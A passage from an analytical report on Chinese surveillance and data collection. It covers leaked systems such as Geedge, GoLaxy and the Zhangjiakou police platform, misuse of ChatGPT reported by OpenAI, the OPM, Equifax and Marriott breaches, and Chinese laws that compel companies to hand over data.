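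In 2024, the last year in the files, the researchers discussed "GPU limitations", meaning a shortage of the chips that run AI models. They then turned back towards knowledge graphs, an older method that stores facts as links, such as "A phoned B" or "B lives with C". Software can follow the links to find everyone within two phone calls of a known activist, but it can use only the kinds of link its designers chose to record. A language model, by contrast, might find something relevant in messy text.

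Mysterium VPN, a privacy software seller relaying The New York Times's reporting on the files, says there is no sign that the prediction system ever went into service. The minutes show only that Geedge's researchers were exploring the idea, but some summaries make the project sound further along than the Times does. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes Geedge as developing tools that estimate a person's political risk before they take any public action, and OODA Loop's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* gives a similar description.

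Benson and Goldstein accept that the predictions may be less accurate than Geedge hopes, but add that a poor system could still do harm by putting innocent people under suspicion. Such mistakes are likely because "harmful" people are presumably rare and the word is even vaguer than "terrorist", so false alarms would be a worse problem than in Xinjiang.

Benson and Goldstein warn that Chinese-built infrastructure abroad could give Beijing a back door into foreign customers' data, but they write that "The Geedge documents do not show this is happening." They base the worry on older suspicions about Chinese telecoms equipment. They are arguing for stricter controls on chip exports, so they would have had every reason to publicise a back door if they had found one. One company's files might not record what an intelligence service does with its products, so the question stays open. None of the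 four named customers is a Western country, and the main danger to people in those four countries is from their own governments.

Geedge looks like a fairly ordinary company. Schneier, in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, quotes reporting that it works with universities, adapts its strategy to different clients and reuses equipment left behind by competitors. American surveillance firms have often started similarly, as academic projects that sought government contracts.

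### The Zhangjiakou police platform

Zhangjiakou is a skiing area near Beijing that hosted part of the 2022 Winter Olympics. In early 2026 Marc Hofer, the German journalist behind the newsletter NetAskari, found an unsecured website among those connected to the Ministry of Public Security. It carried the police insignia and the title "Dynamic Control Platform for Overseas Personnel". NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes* ties it to Origin Dynamic, a Beijing firm linked to police surveillance.

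The platform had entries for nearly 12,000 people, according to OODA Loop's *How China Keeps Tabs on Foreigners*. They included fugitives, people from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and more than 700 foreigners living in the city. About 350 were foreign journalists who had worked in Beijing in 2021, most of whom presumably had no connection to Zhangjiakou. Each journalist's profile had a photograph, passport details, a mobile number and a date of birth, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *The mysterious database that provides clues to China's foreign surveillance*, and Hofer found his own profile among them.

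NetAskari gives the most detailed description in *Sharp Eyes*. The journalists' photos look like those officials take at the Beijing visa office, so whoever filled the database probably had access to government files. For people arriving by train, the platform lists the carriage and seat. It also has fields for hotel stays, hospital visits, addresses, employers and petrol purchases. Hofer guesses that the petrol records reflect a fear of protesters setting themselves on fire.

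Face recognition connects many of these records. One source is the ski-pass system, which photographs skiers and checks their faces. Hofer had thought police use of such private sensors was mostly a fantasy of Western commentators, but he changed his mind after seeing the ski pictures.

The platform can also map relationships, based on how often cameras record people together. As a hypothetical example, suppose two strangers each pass the same camera once a day, at a random moment within the same ten hours. The chance that they pass within a minute of each other is about one in 300, so over 300 days it should happen about once. Two friends who meet there every week would be recorded together more than 40 times, so the software could find them by ignoring low counts. Without that filter, accidental links would fill the diagram, because 700 residents form about 245,000 pairs. Colleagues who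 catch the same bus would be harder to tell from friends, because they would have a high count even if they never spoke.

Police were probably not running this copy of the platform. NetAskari calls it a test system with no connection to live data. Everyone in it had a risk level of 63%, which is obviously a placeholder, and the report-writing tool produced text full of formatting errors. Over three months, Hofer saw a few small changes to the interface, after which the server became increasingly unstable.

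Still, some of the tracking data looks real. The platform marked a few journalists as "trackable", including Sophia Yan, formerly the London Telegraph's correspondent in China. It listed 78 sightings of Yan at a single intersection, and others at supermarkets and subway stations. It also marked an American journalist, whom the ski-pass system had photographed in snow gear. The photograph is better evidence than the sightings, which a developer could have made up to fill a screen, because it had to come from a real camera at a ski resort.

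Hofer had found police dashboards before, and some contained only invented data. Bitter Winter, a magazine about religion and human rights, describes a mock-up on an American server that recommended early-warning systems at train stations and further investigation of a person's contacts. Unlike such mock-ups, the Zhangjiakou platform contained real passports and photographs. This does not prove that it went into service, because police might well give a contractor a sample of real records for a demonstration.

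In *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, an interview with Hofer for the German broadcaster DW, Zheng (2026) goes too far in treating the platform as a finished product. Zheng writes that such upgrades have made the old game of shaking off plainclothes police obsolete, but a test system with one risk score for everyone can't support that claim. Zheng does give a reason to think similar products are reaching the police. In 2025 a district police bureau in Shanghai awarded a $200,000 contract for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System".

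Hofer also noticed that one chart singled out citizens of the "Five Eyes" countries, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He takes this as a sign of blanket suspicion. He may be right, but one chart in a demonstration is weak evidence of how the police treat people from those countries.

Tracking foreign journalists in China endangers the people they meet more than the journalists themselves. Hofer told Zheng that police who see whom a reporter is meeting can phone those people and intimidate them. This is a serious use of Western citizens' data, but the records, like most in Xinjiang's system, depend on people being in China.

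### The Jinan University database

Jinan University, in Guangzhou, specialises in the affairs of overseas Chinese. It belongs to the united front, the Communist Party's effort to win support from people outside the Party, including ethnic Chinese abroad. The university's Big Data Center for overseas Chinese affairs says it was founded in April 2021 on the orders of the Party's United Front Work Department, and its mandate is to carry out tasks the department assigns. NetAskari obtained scores of the center's documents, which Newsweek and others reported on in November 2026.

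*China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026) focuses on five documents about the chip industry. The centre's researchers started with more than 12,000 chip professionals worldwide, found through LinkedIn, Google Patents, Facebook and Twitter. They identified about 440 ethnic Chinese, then chose 11 "leading talents" for cultivation. One was a senior employee of Skymizer, a Taiwanese company. The file maps that person's professional contacts and notes "a positive attitude toward the development of mainland Chinese chip enterprises".

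The documents recommend approaching such people through hometown, alumni and professional associations, tracking them over the long term, and matching them with Chinese companies that need their skills. The stated aim is to make China independent of foreign chip technology. Much of this is ordinary recruitment, and an American headhunter might make a very similar list, but this client is a political department of the Communist Party. The documents also list an office of the Ministry of State Security in Guangdong as a frequent reader of the centre's reports.

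CNews' *Китай устроил массовую ИИ-слежку за своими гражданами по всему миру* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in the security publication Dark Reading, reports that NetAskari told the publication the project mixed open government publicity with elements of espionage. Some of the data went into propaganda campaigns, and some was for finding people in politics and business who might become good intelligence sources or unknowingly help a spying operation. CNews adds that the full scale is still unknown.

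AI's role is unclear. CNews describes the system as built on AI and big data, but Feng and Tatlow only presume that the centre used AI to search for chip experts. A simple program could have made a rough first selection from surnames and universities. Language models would be more useful for the next step, reading several hundred people's posts, patents and career histories and summarising each person's attitude to China, though a team of students could also do this in a few weeks.

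Still, the method avoids the many false matches that a broad search for recruits would produce. One person can check eleven names, and a wrong choice leads to little more than an awkward conversation. AI can therefore be useful here without being very accurate, as long as people check the short list.

Of the four systems, this one has the clearest evidence of finished work, because the centre wrote reports and sent them up the hierarchy. According to many of the documents, senior officials read them. Feng and Tatlow cannot confirm this but find it plausible. They note that a report's writers gain prestige when high officials read it, which also gives the writers a reason to exaggerate. Newsweek tried but failed to reach the people it had identified at Skymizer, and there is no public evidence that anyone approached any of the 11. Appearing on the list does not suggest that a person did anything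 wrong.

All the sources named in the chip documents are public websites, and most belong to American companies. Beijing could read a LinkedIn page without forcing disclosure, selling anyone an AI product or hacking a server. None of the five routes quite covers reading public pages, although it may be the easiest way to learn about a professional abroad.

### GoLaxy

GoLaxy is a data and AI company in Beijing that grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body that also produced Geedge. Benson and Goldstein found 399 pages of its internal documents, and The New York Times reported on them in August 2025. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* summarises the analysis that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, later did on its own.

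Chinese companies had been compiling profiles of foreigners for years. In 2020, an unsecured server exposed a Shenzhen Zhenhua Data Technology database on more than 2 million people, including over 50,000 Americans, International Business Times reported. Most of the data came from social media and other public sources. According to DW's *Data leak exposes China's new 'hybrid warfare'*, analysts who examined it thought up to 20% came from non-public sources, and they suspected hacking but were not certain. GoLaxy's documents go further by describing how to use the profiles to influence people.

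GoLaxy's main product, the GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System, collects news and social media posts and measures which stories are spreading. It then identifies influential people. GoLaxy claims that around the time of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law, it sifted 180,000 Twitter users and found about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. AI tools write posts in different styles for different audiences, and hundreds of fake accounts publish them and reply automatically.

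The files on Taiwan are the most extensive.

| Subject | Records on Taiwan |
| --- | --- |
| Household registrations | About 23 million |
| Politicians with detailed profiles | 170 |
| Political parties | 75 |
| Companies | 1,478 |
| Religious organisations | More than 13,000 |
| Civic associations | Nearly 24,000 |

Taiwan has about 23 million people, so the household records would cover almost everyone. Doublethink Lab says the records came from closed databases, which suggests that someone stole, leaked or bought them. Most of the rest is information that someone could collect by reading newspapers carefully. A knowledge graph links each party to its leaders and ideology and has a field for its "attitude toward China". An analyst could use it to find which politicians lead anti-China campaigns in a particular town.

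GoLaxy also planned to classify people mentioned across a set of at least 50,000 news articles as hardline, friendly, swing or objective, with at least 1,000 people in each group. It planned to create 100 or more artificial personas that could talk in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English. These were targets in project documents, and it isn't clear that GoLaxy met them.

Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports, citing Vanderbilt researchers, that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other political and thought leaders. The 117 figure is the best known for the United States, but it may be a mistake. Doublethink Lab instead found a dashboard covering every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 voting members. The repeated 117 seems unlikely to be a coincidence, and one side may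 have misread the document. Doublethink Lab also counts more than 4,000 political figures, 5,000 journalists, 1,000 academic experts and 10,000 researchers. It describes the dashboard as a template for American elections, so it is unclear how much GoLaxy had filled in.

GoLaxy denied most of this to The New York Times. It said it had not built a bot network or a psychological profiling operation, and had done no work on elections in Hong Kong or elsewhere. It also said it relied mainly on open-source data and did not specially collect information on American officials. The last point could be partly true, since details about members of Congress are easy to find, but it doesn't account for Taiwan's household records.

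The denial of election work is hard to reconcile with a weekly report in the files. The report covers 25 November to 1 December 2023, shortly before Taiwan's presidential election, and tracks 634,448 items of online content about the candidates and their arguments. However, monitoring an election differs from interfering in it, and political consultants everywhere do similar monitoring.

There is less evidence that GoLaxy ran fake accounts. Doublethink Lab confidently attributes four to the company, partly because GoLaxy engineers who appear in the documents had followed or befriended two of them. GoLaxy promises hundreds in its sales material. It also admits in the documents that it is hard to create convincing accounts in bulk without the platforms noticing, and recommends a separate device for each person's cluster of accounts. AI has made the posts cheaper to produce, but GoLaxy still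 needed phones, foreign numbers and people to manage them.

GoLaxy's list of active clients is better evidence of demand than its GoPro pitch, which was apparently meant for leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list includes the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the government's Taiwan Affairs Office, and Unit 61716, a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. The documents also list iFlyTek, which supplied the Shanghai court software, as a partner through one of its subsidiaries.

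GoLaxy is one of several contractors in the business that the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) examines. X's head of product has alleged that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform, though the essay does not confirm that figure. Even a large network may persuade very few people. Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence network, used 90 Facebook accounts and 13 Instagram profiles to attack the Tibetan exile leader Penpa Tsering during the 2026 exile elections. HRIC reports that almost no real users responded.

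Campaigns with little reach can still hurt the individuals they target. After Apple Peiqing Ni, the founder of the UK-based China Dissent Network, posted about commemorating Tiananmen, bots on X repeatedly tagged her in AI-generated images that showed her as a promiscuous drug addict. X's automated systems found no violation, and the company suspended the account only after The Guardian asked about it. Whoever ran the bots needed only Ni's name, a few photographs and an account to tag, not a detailed profile of her.

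### What Chinese users asked ChatGPT to do

OpenAI has found similar projects among its own users. Its February 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a group of banned accounts that probably operated from China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales descriptions for a tool that would read posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and other platforms. The users said it looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and passed the results to Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run on other models, including a version of Meta's Llama.

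OpenAI's October 2025 report described users with apparent links to the Chinese government. One wanted help with a proposal for software that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. Another asked for promotional material about a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Neither asked ChatGPT to carry out the surveillance. Others asked it to find out who funded an X account critical of Beijing, or who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The models returned only public information.

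The clearest refusal is in a February 2026 report. A user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign to discredit Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi, and the model declined. Some weeks later, the user asked for help editing a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

OpenAI can only see what people type into its own products, and it has an interest in showing that it catches abuse. But the requests are useful evidence because the users did not write them for publication. Like the other leaks, they show that people working for Chinese authorities want AI to watch Chinese critics and minorities, including those abroad. American companies have limited control over such use. OpenAI can ban an account and its models can refuse a request, but Meta cannot do the same to someone who has downloaded Llama, and a Chinese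 official using a Chinese model does not need permission from either company.

### Evidence of use

Each of these systems contains something real, but the evidence that anyone used it varies a lot.

| System | People covered | Evidence of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geedge, traffic monitoring | Internet users in China and countries that buy it | Exports to at least four countries |
| Geedge, prediction | People deemed "harmful" | Research notes only |
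| Zhangjiakou platform | Nearly 12,000, including about 350 journalists | Real records in a test system |
| Jinan database | More than 12,000 chip professionals in one project | Finished reports, but no known approach to a target |
| GoLaxy | Nearly all of Taiwan, thousands of prominent Americans | Named clients, a weekly report, four accounts |

The exposed systems provide no evidence of routine surveillance of a Western population. Doublethink Lab's figures for GoLaxy's American dashboard total roughly 20,000 people, about one American in 17,000, most of them with public careers. Chinese abroad, Taiwanese and foreigners who have lived in China have much more reason to worry.

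This evidence is also a biased sample, because it comes from organisations that lost their files or left a server open, which a competent intelligence service would try to avoid. Such a service's best systems might be far better than the Zhangjiakou platform without any outsider knowing. Detailed press coverage can also make an unfinished demonstration look like a national system. The leaks are therefore better evidence of what Chinese agencies want than of the most they can do.

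The material on Americans is also limited by what public websites contain. They are good sources for a senator's speeches or an engineer's patents, but they have little about an ordinary person's debts, illnesses or phone calls. Beijing would need non-public records to learn about those.

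## Stolen records: from the 2015 personnel breach to the telecom hacks

American officials say Chinese hackers stole records of this kind throughout the 2010s, before the contest over language models began. The victims included a government personnel office, a health insurer, a credit-reporting agency and a hotel chain. In 2024 officials said several telephone companies were also victims.

### The five breaches

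The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) manages the US government's workforce and kept background checks on people who had applied for sensitive jobs. In 2015 it disclosed two intrusions. In one, hackers reached the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. In the other, according to Defense Daily, they took data on 19.7 million people who had applied for a background check and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses or partners. The files covered health, finances, criminal history, relatives and acquaintances, and some included findings from investigators' interviews. OPM (2015) later raised its count of people with stolen fingerprints from 1.1 million to 5.6 million.

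Hackers stole data on 78.8 million people from Anthem, a health insurer, and sent it to China in January 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Member of Sophisticated China-Based Hacking Group Indicted for Series of Computer Intrusions* summarises the charges, which list names, addresses, Social Security numbers, and employment and income data, but no medical files.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* describes a three-month intrusion, disclosed in 2017, into Equifax, a company that collects Americans' credit histories. Four members of a Chinese army research institute allegedly ran about 9,000 queries on the company's system and took the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 145 million people.

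Intruders had access to the reservation system of Starwood, a hotel group Marriott bought in 2016, from about July 2014 to September 2018. The FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, says they accessed 339 million guest records and 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers. Many of the records included arrival and departure details, according to the South China Morning Post's *US believes Chinese intelligence was behind massive Marriott hack*.

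Microsoft gave the name Salt Typhoon to the hackers who broke into American telephone companies. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that hackers affiliated with China had stolen customers' call records from several companies. The hackers had also intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mainly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

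The evidence against Beijing is stronger in some cases than in others.

| Breach | Strongest public attribution | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPM | Attorney general's statement, 2020 | Published without evidence |
| Anthem | Indictment of hackers in China, 2019 | Alleges no government link |
| Equifax | Indictment of four Chinese soldiers, 2020 | Untested in court |
| Marriott | Secretary of state's statement, 2018 | Investigation unfinished at the time |
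| Salt Typhoon | FBI and CISA statement, 2024; Treasury sanctions on a Sichuan company, 2025 | Most of the evidence is secret |

Officials were slow to blame China for the OPM breach. In June 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called Beijing "the leading suspect", SecurityWeek reported, but the White House declined to confirm it. In February 2020 Attorney General William Barr attributed the OPM, Anthem, Marriott and Equifax thefts to China (*Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*). Nine months earlier, his department had not connected the Anthem hackers to any government, as Rappler noted.

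In the Marriott case, security firms found computer code that Chinese hackers had used before, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This suggests Chinese involvement, but hackers can copy each other's code. Two people briefed on the inquiry cautioned that it was too early to be sure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. investigators point to China in the Marriott data hack* (2018). In the Anthem case, the company says that nobody ever linked any fraud to the breach, according to *Chinese Nationals Indicted in Massive Anthem Hack* (Commins, 2019). This fits espionage better than ordinary crime, because criminals would probably have sold the data.

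China denies all of these accusations. Its Foreign Ministry dismissed the OPM accusation as "absurd logic", according to Lincoln Daily News, and a spokesman denied any part in the Marriott hack. Three weeks after the Equifax charges, the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese government and industry since 2008. Fortune (2020) called this a remarkable departure, because China rarely publishes evidence of American hacking. Clapper had already acknowledged to the Senate in 2015 that the United States also practises cyberespionage and is "not bad at it".

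The hackers did not need advanced AI to get in. They sent Anthem's employees emails with malicious links and exploited a flaw in the software behind Equifax's website. The FTC alleges that Marriott and Starwood had poor password controls and outdated software. Its settlement requires them to keep personal information only as long as they reasonably need it, which would limit the damage from another theft.

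### How joined records expose a person

The stolen OPM data included background checks on State Department employees, but presumably not on the CIA officers who pose as diplomats. According to HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, officials feared that China would compare the checks with a list of embassy staff. Anyone on the list without a check could be a CIA officer.

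Suppose an American embassy in East Africa has 60 staff, and 48 of them appear in the stolen background checks. Online profiles show that seven of the other 12 joined the State Department after the theft. That leaves five people, any of whom might be a spy or a diplomat whose file the hackers missed.

Hotel records can narrow this down. Suppose Chinese investigators suspect that one of their officials met the CIA during three one-night trips abroad, and the records show that one of the five Americans was in the same city on all three nights. If that person spends 20 nights a year travelling, spread evenly over ten cities, the chance that they are in the right city on a given night is 20/365 × 1/10, or about one in 180. The chance of matching all three nights by coincidence is about one in 6 million.

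This result depends on the personnel file, which narrows the search to five candidates. With so few, a coincidental match is very unlikely, unless something like a series of trade fairs drew both people to the same cities. If the investigators had instead searched the hotel records of 100 million guests with the same travel habits, about 16 innocent people would have matched. CSET argues more generally that the vulnerability comes from combining data rather than from any single piece. An ordinary database could do everything in this example.

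### What Beijing reportedly did with the files

Around 2013, Chinese operatives began identifying undercover CIA staff travelling to Africa and Europe, according to three former American officials cited in Zach Dorfman's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, published in Foreign Policy. Sometimes they identified staff as soon as the staff had cleared passport control. CIA officials believed that China had combined stolen travel, health and personnel records, but they had no conclusive proof.

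The dates support only part of that explanation. The Anthem and Starwood intrusions began in 2014, too late to account for anything in 2013. The OPM files are a possible source, since a former official told Dorfman that American intelligence knew of an initial intrusion there in 2012. China also had other sources. By about 2010 its security services had built databases of flights and passengers, and they stole biometric data from Bangkok's international airport. Between 2010 and 2012 they destroyed the CIA's network of agents in China, and some of the captured agents may have described the Americans they had met.

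Two American officials said in a 2015 Los Angeles Times report that, by combining hacked databases, foreign agencies had compromised at least one secret network of engineers and scientists who helped undercover officers abroad. Truthdig's *China and Russia Are Cross-Indexing Hacked Data to Identify U.S. Spies* quotes the report.

The CIA pulled a number of officers out of the Beijing embassy in 2015 as a precaution. The move shows how seriously it took the risk, but isn't evidence that China had identified anyone. Staff of two other intelligence agencies were also at risk, according to CNN (2015). Officials told the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that exposure might keep many officers from ever working abroad again (*U.S. officials worry hacked data exposes spies posted in China*). Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA official, was less alarmed. He told Dorfman that officers already assumed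 that good tradecraft, not their cover, would protect their operations.

Nearly all of this comes from current or former American officials, many of them anonymous, and outsiders cannot check it. The people reportedly harmed are spies, their sources and their families. In one case, Chinese operatives tried to entrap an American official's wife while she was on a school trip to China with her children. William Evanina, then the top US counter-intelligence official, told Foreign Policy that China also uses bulk data to track dissidents, but the article gives no example involving these breaches.

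There is one report of Chinese spies using AI to build files on foreigners, a December 2023 New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Chinese spy agency rising to challenge CIA*. According to meeting memos the Times obtained, officers of the Ministry of State Security complained to contractors during the pandemic about the cameras that watch Beijing's embassy district. They wanted a program that would produce instant dossiers on people of interest there, using licence plates, phone data, contacts and footage from scores of cameras. American officials and a person with knowledge of the deal told the Times that the ministry had such a system by then.

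The article does not mention the stolen American records. If the ministry has connected them to its system, a sighting outside the embassy could bring up a diplomat's old debts and hotel stays. But the system's known sources are mostly cameras and phones in Beijing, so, like the Zhangjiakou police platform, it seems to depend on the target being in China.

### What language models would add

Barr said that the thefts could feed both China's development of AI tools and its "intelligence targeting packages", meaning files on people whom spies might approach. Most of this data is of doubtful use for AI development, because a language model would learn almost nothing from 145 million Social Security numbers. Its use for intelligence targeting is much more plausible.

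How much AI helps with linking stolen records depends on the type of record. Most of the Anthem and Equifax data would fit in a table, and any database can link the two sets by Social Security number. A language model would make the search more convenient but reveal nothing new. Hotel records are harder to link because the same guest may appear as Bob Smith, Robert Smith and R. J. Smith. A model could match these names, though older software can often do so using a birth date and address.

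The largest gain is probably in reading free text, such as the findings from OPM's interviews. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 330 years of full-time work to read a million files of 10,000 words each. A model that costs a dollar per million words could read them for $10,000. It could also translate and summarise each file, and recognise a gambling problem in an interview that never mentions debt.

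However, 330 analysts who read English could have finished the job in a year, and China could have afforded them in 2015. A keyword search could have picked out the most promising files, so they would not have needed to read everything. AI makes more difference for files that did not seem worth an analyst's time, such as those of junior staff.

The model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly marked 1% of the million files as showing serious debt, officers would have 10,000 false leads. Rereading those would take one person a little over three years, so a small team could manage it.

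A former senior National Security Agency official told Dorfman that Chinese agencies could already sift large stolen datasets quickly by about 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. No public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows them running language models over the records from these five breaches. The closest parallel is Geedge's research on intercepted internet traffic. Still, it would be surprising if nobody had tried, since a downloaded open-weight model would probably be good enough.

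### How old records lose value

Birth dates and fingerprints stay the same for life, and Social Security numbers rarely change. Adult American passports are valid for ten years, so every one whose number was stolen from Starwood will have expired by late 2028. Addresses, incomes and debts go out of date sooner. An intelligence officer who offers someone money because of a debt they repaid in 2016 will probably fail to recruit them.

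Looking for embassy staff whose names are missing from the stolen background checks is a much less reliable way to find spies than it was in 2015. If 6% of diplomats leave each year and recruits replace them, only about half of those who served in 2015 are still there 11 years later. In an embassy of 60, about 30 people would be missing from the records just because they joined later, making it hard to pick out the few spies among them.

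The stolen files are still useful for investigating the past. A hotel record from 2015 can expose someone who met a CIA officer then, even if both have since retired. Clapper called the OPM breach "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years", and some files may have become more valuable, because a junior applicant from 2010 may now run a department.

OPM warned in 2015 that the ability to misuse fingerprints was limited but could change "as technology evolves". The clearest danger is to an officer who crosses a border under a false name and whose prints match an old American file. Computers could match fingerprints long before 2015, but a spy service needs a second set of prints to compare, such as the biometric data from Bangkok's airport. Newer records that China steals from telephone companies or buys can similarly bring an old file up to date.

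### Recruitment through job sites

Chinese spies can also get current information by recruiting people who have it. On 3 June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued a bulletin on recruitment through networking and job sites, which The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* calls their first joint bulletin of its kind. It describes thousands of adverts.

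The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes how military intelligence officers pose as recruiters for consultancies outside China and advertise for defence or foreign-policy analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They rank the résumés by each applicant's likely access to sensitive information and ask candidates for a trial report. They then pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report and press for non-public information.

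The Chinese embassy in London called the allegation "entirely fabricated", according to Reuters' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026). Later that month, the FBI disabled 13 websites that it suspected Chinese intelligence of using to target Americans with security clearances, according to The Star's *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials* (2026).

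The agencies mention neither AI nor stolen records. A language model could rank résumés quickly, but collecting them through job adverts predates the chatbot boom. An American official told The New York Times that around 2018 a Singaporean working for the Ministry of State Security was posting job adverts under the name of a prominent American consulting firm.

If the OPM files had given Beijing a reliable list of people to recruit, its officers would have less reason to advertise. Their advertising is only weak evidence that the files did not provide such a list, because military intelligence may not have access to everything the ministry holds. But a résumé is more current than an 11-year-old background check, and it comes from someone who wants paid work. An officer could still look up the applicant in the stolen files afterwards.

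## TikTok, DeepSeek and Chinese law on handing over data

The Chinese companies ByteDance and DeepSeek have gathered data on large numbers of Westerners, ByteDance through the video app TikTok and DeepSeek through its chatbot. American officials say Chinese law could force either company to hand over its data, so Beijing would not need to steal it.

### What the laws require

The most quoted law is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen "shall support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work". Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies (the Ministry of State Security and the intelligence branches of the police and the army) to require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". With the required papers, their officers may enter restricted places, question people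 and examine files. Anyone who obstructs them faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

Neither article mentions data. The Cybersecurity Law comes closer to requiring companies to hand it over. Article 30 of the version in force since January 2026, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), requires "network operators" to give the police and state security agencies technical support in national-security and criminal cases. The term covers anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which includes almost any internet company. Operators must also keep network logs for at least six months and verify the identity of people using services such as messaging, so they will usually have data to hand over. A translation kept by NIAID, an American medical research institute, includes the penalties for refusing,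 which are mostly fines.

The clearest duty to hand over data is in Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). When the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, companies and individuals "shall cooperate". The agencies must first complete "strict approval formalities", but the article does not require a judge's approval. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $74,000), and its managers face fines of up to 100,000 yuan each.

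Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without official approval, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, a Stanford translation. In serious cases the fine is up to 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing the Chinese police. If an American sued a Chinese chatbot company for misusing their records, the company might therefore be legally unable to send the evidence to the court.

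A fine of $74,000 would not deter a company the size of ByteDance from disobeying. If a large company obeys, it is more likely because the authorities can detain its staff, withhold licences and obstruct its business in many other ways.

### How far the duty reaches

American officials read these laws as imposing a duty to hand over anything on request. The US counter-intelligence centre NCSC (2023) warned that the laws give Beijing wider legal grounds for accessing data held by American firms in China, and might compel those firms' Chinese employees to help its spies. The Canadian government's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes citizens' duty to cooperate with the security agencies.

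Murray Scot Tanner, an American policy analyst, argued in Lawfare in 2017 that the intelligence law shifted citizens' obligations from defence to offence. The older Counterespionage Law mostly protected China from foreign spies, while the new law also covered China's own spying. But Tanner pointed out that earlier laws had already given officials similar powers to enter premises and inspect records, so the 2017 law may have changed less than is often assumed.

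Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University took the opposite view in the Financial Times, calling Article 7 "often misunderstood" and arguing that intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) treats Gu's article as part of an effort by Party legal authorities to defend the law abroad. Article 11 gives Gu some support, because it directs the intelligence agencies towards information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China. But Article 10 lets them work abroad as well as at home, and Article 2 counts "economic and social" development among the interests they serve, which an official could use to justify most requests.

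Jeremy Daum, who translates and analyses Chinese law, made a more careful case for a narrow reading in 2024. He doubted that the drafters of Article 7 meant it to make people actively gather or share information. The article has no penalty of its own, and the law punishes only those who obstruct intelligence work. Daum still thought a company would find it very hard to refuse a direct request from the police or security services, whatever the law's exact meaning.

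This view seems the most convincing. Critics of Article 7 are right about the danger, but the article is vague. The Data Security Law is better evidence because it explicitly requires cooperation and sets a fine for refusing. Even that law probably matters less than the Party's power over courts and companies. American authorities can also compel companies to disclose data, including some data stored abroad, but a company can challenge the order before an independent judge.

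Lawyers also disagree about whether the intelligence law applies outside China. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei submitted an opinion from a Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, that the law did not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries or their employees. A Swedish firm, Mannheimer Swartling, concluded in 2019 that the law applied to all Chinese citizens and could apply to foreign subsidiaries, although the firm worked from an English translation and did not use Chinese methods of interpretation. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish brief on the law's consequences for companies, Carlsson (2025) notes that several Chinese security laws are written to apply abroad and define national security broadly.

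Who can open a person's records matters more to that person than where the records are stored. If an engineer in Beijing can read a file on a server in Virginia, Chinese police can pressure the engineer. If nobody in China has access, the Chinese government would need a hacker or the help of someone outside its reach.

### TikTok's data and who could see it

TikTok's recommendation algorithm chooses videos for each user based on what they watch, follow and comment on. ByteDance developed and maintained the algorithm in China. When the Supreme Court decided *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* in 2025, the app had more than 170 million users in the United States.

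The Court's opinion lists the data that worried the government, including users' ages, phone numbers, precise locations, internet addresses, private messages and viewing histories. If a user agreed to share their phone's contact list, TikTok could also read the names, photographs, job titles and notes in it. Many people on these lists would never have installed the app. If one user in ten shared a list of 200 people, TikTok would have received 3.4 billion entries, about ten for every American.

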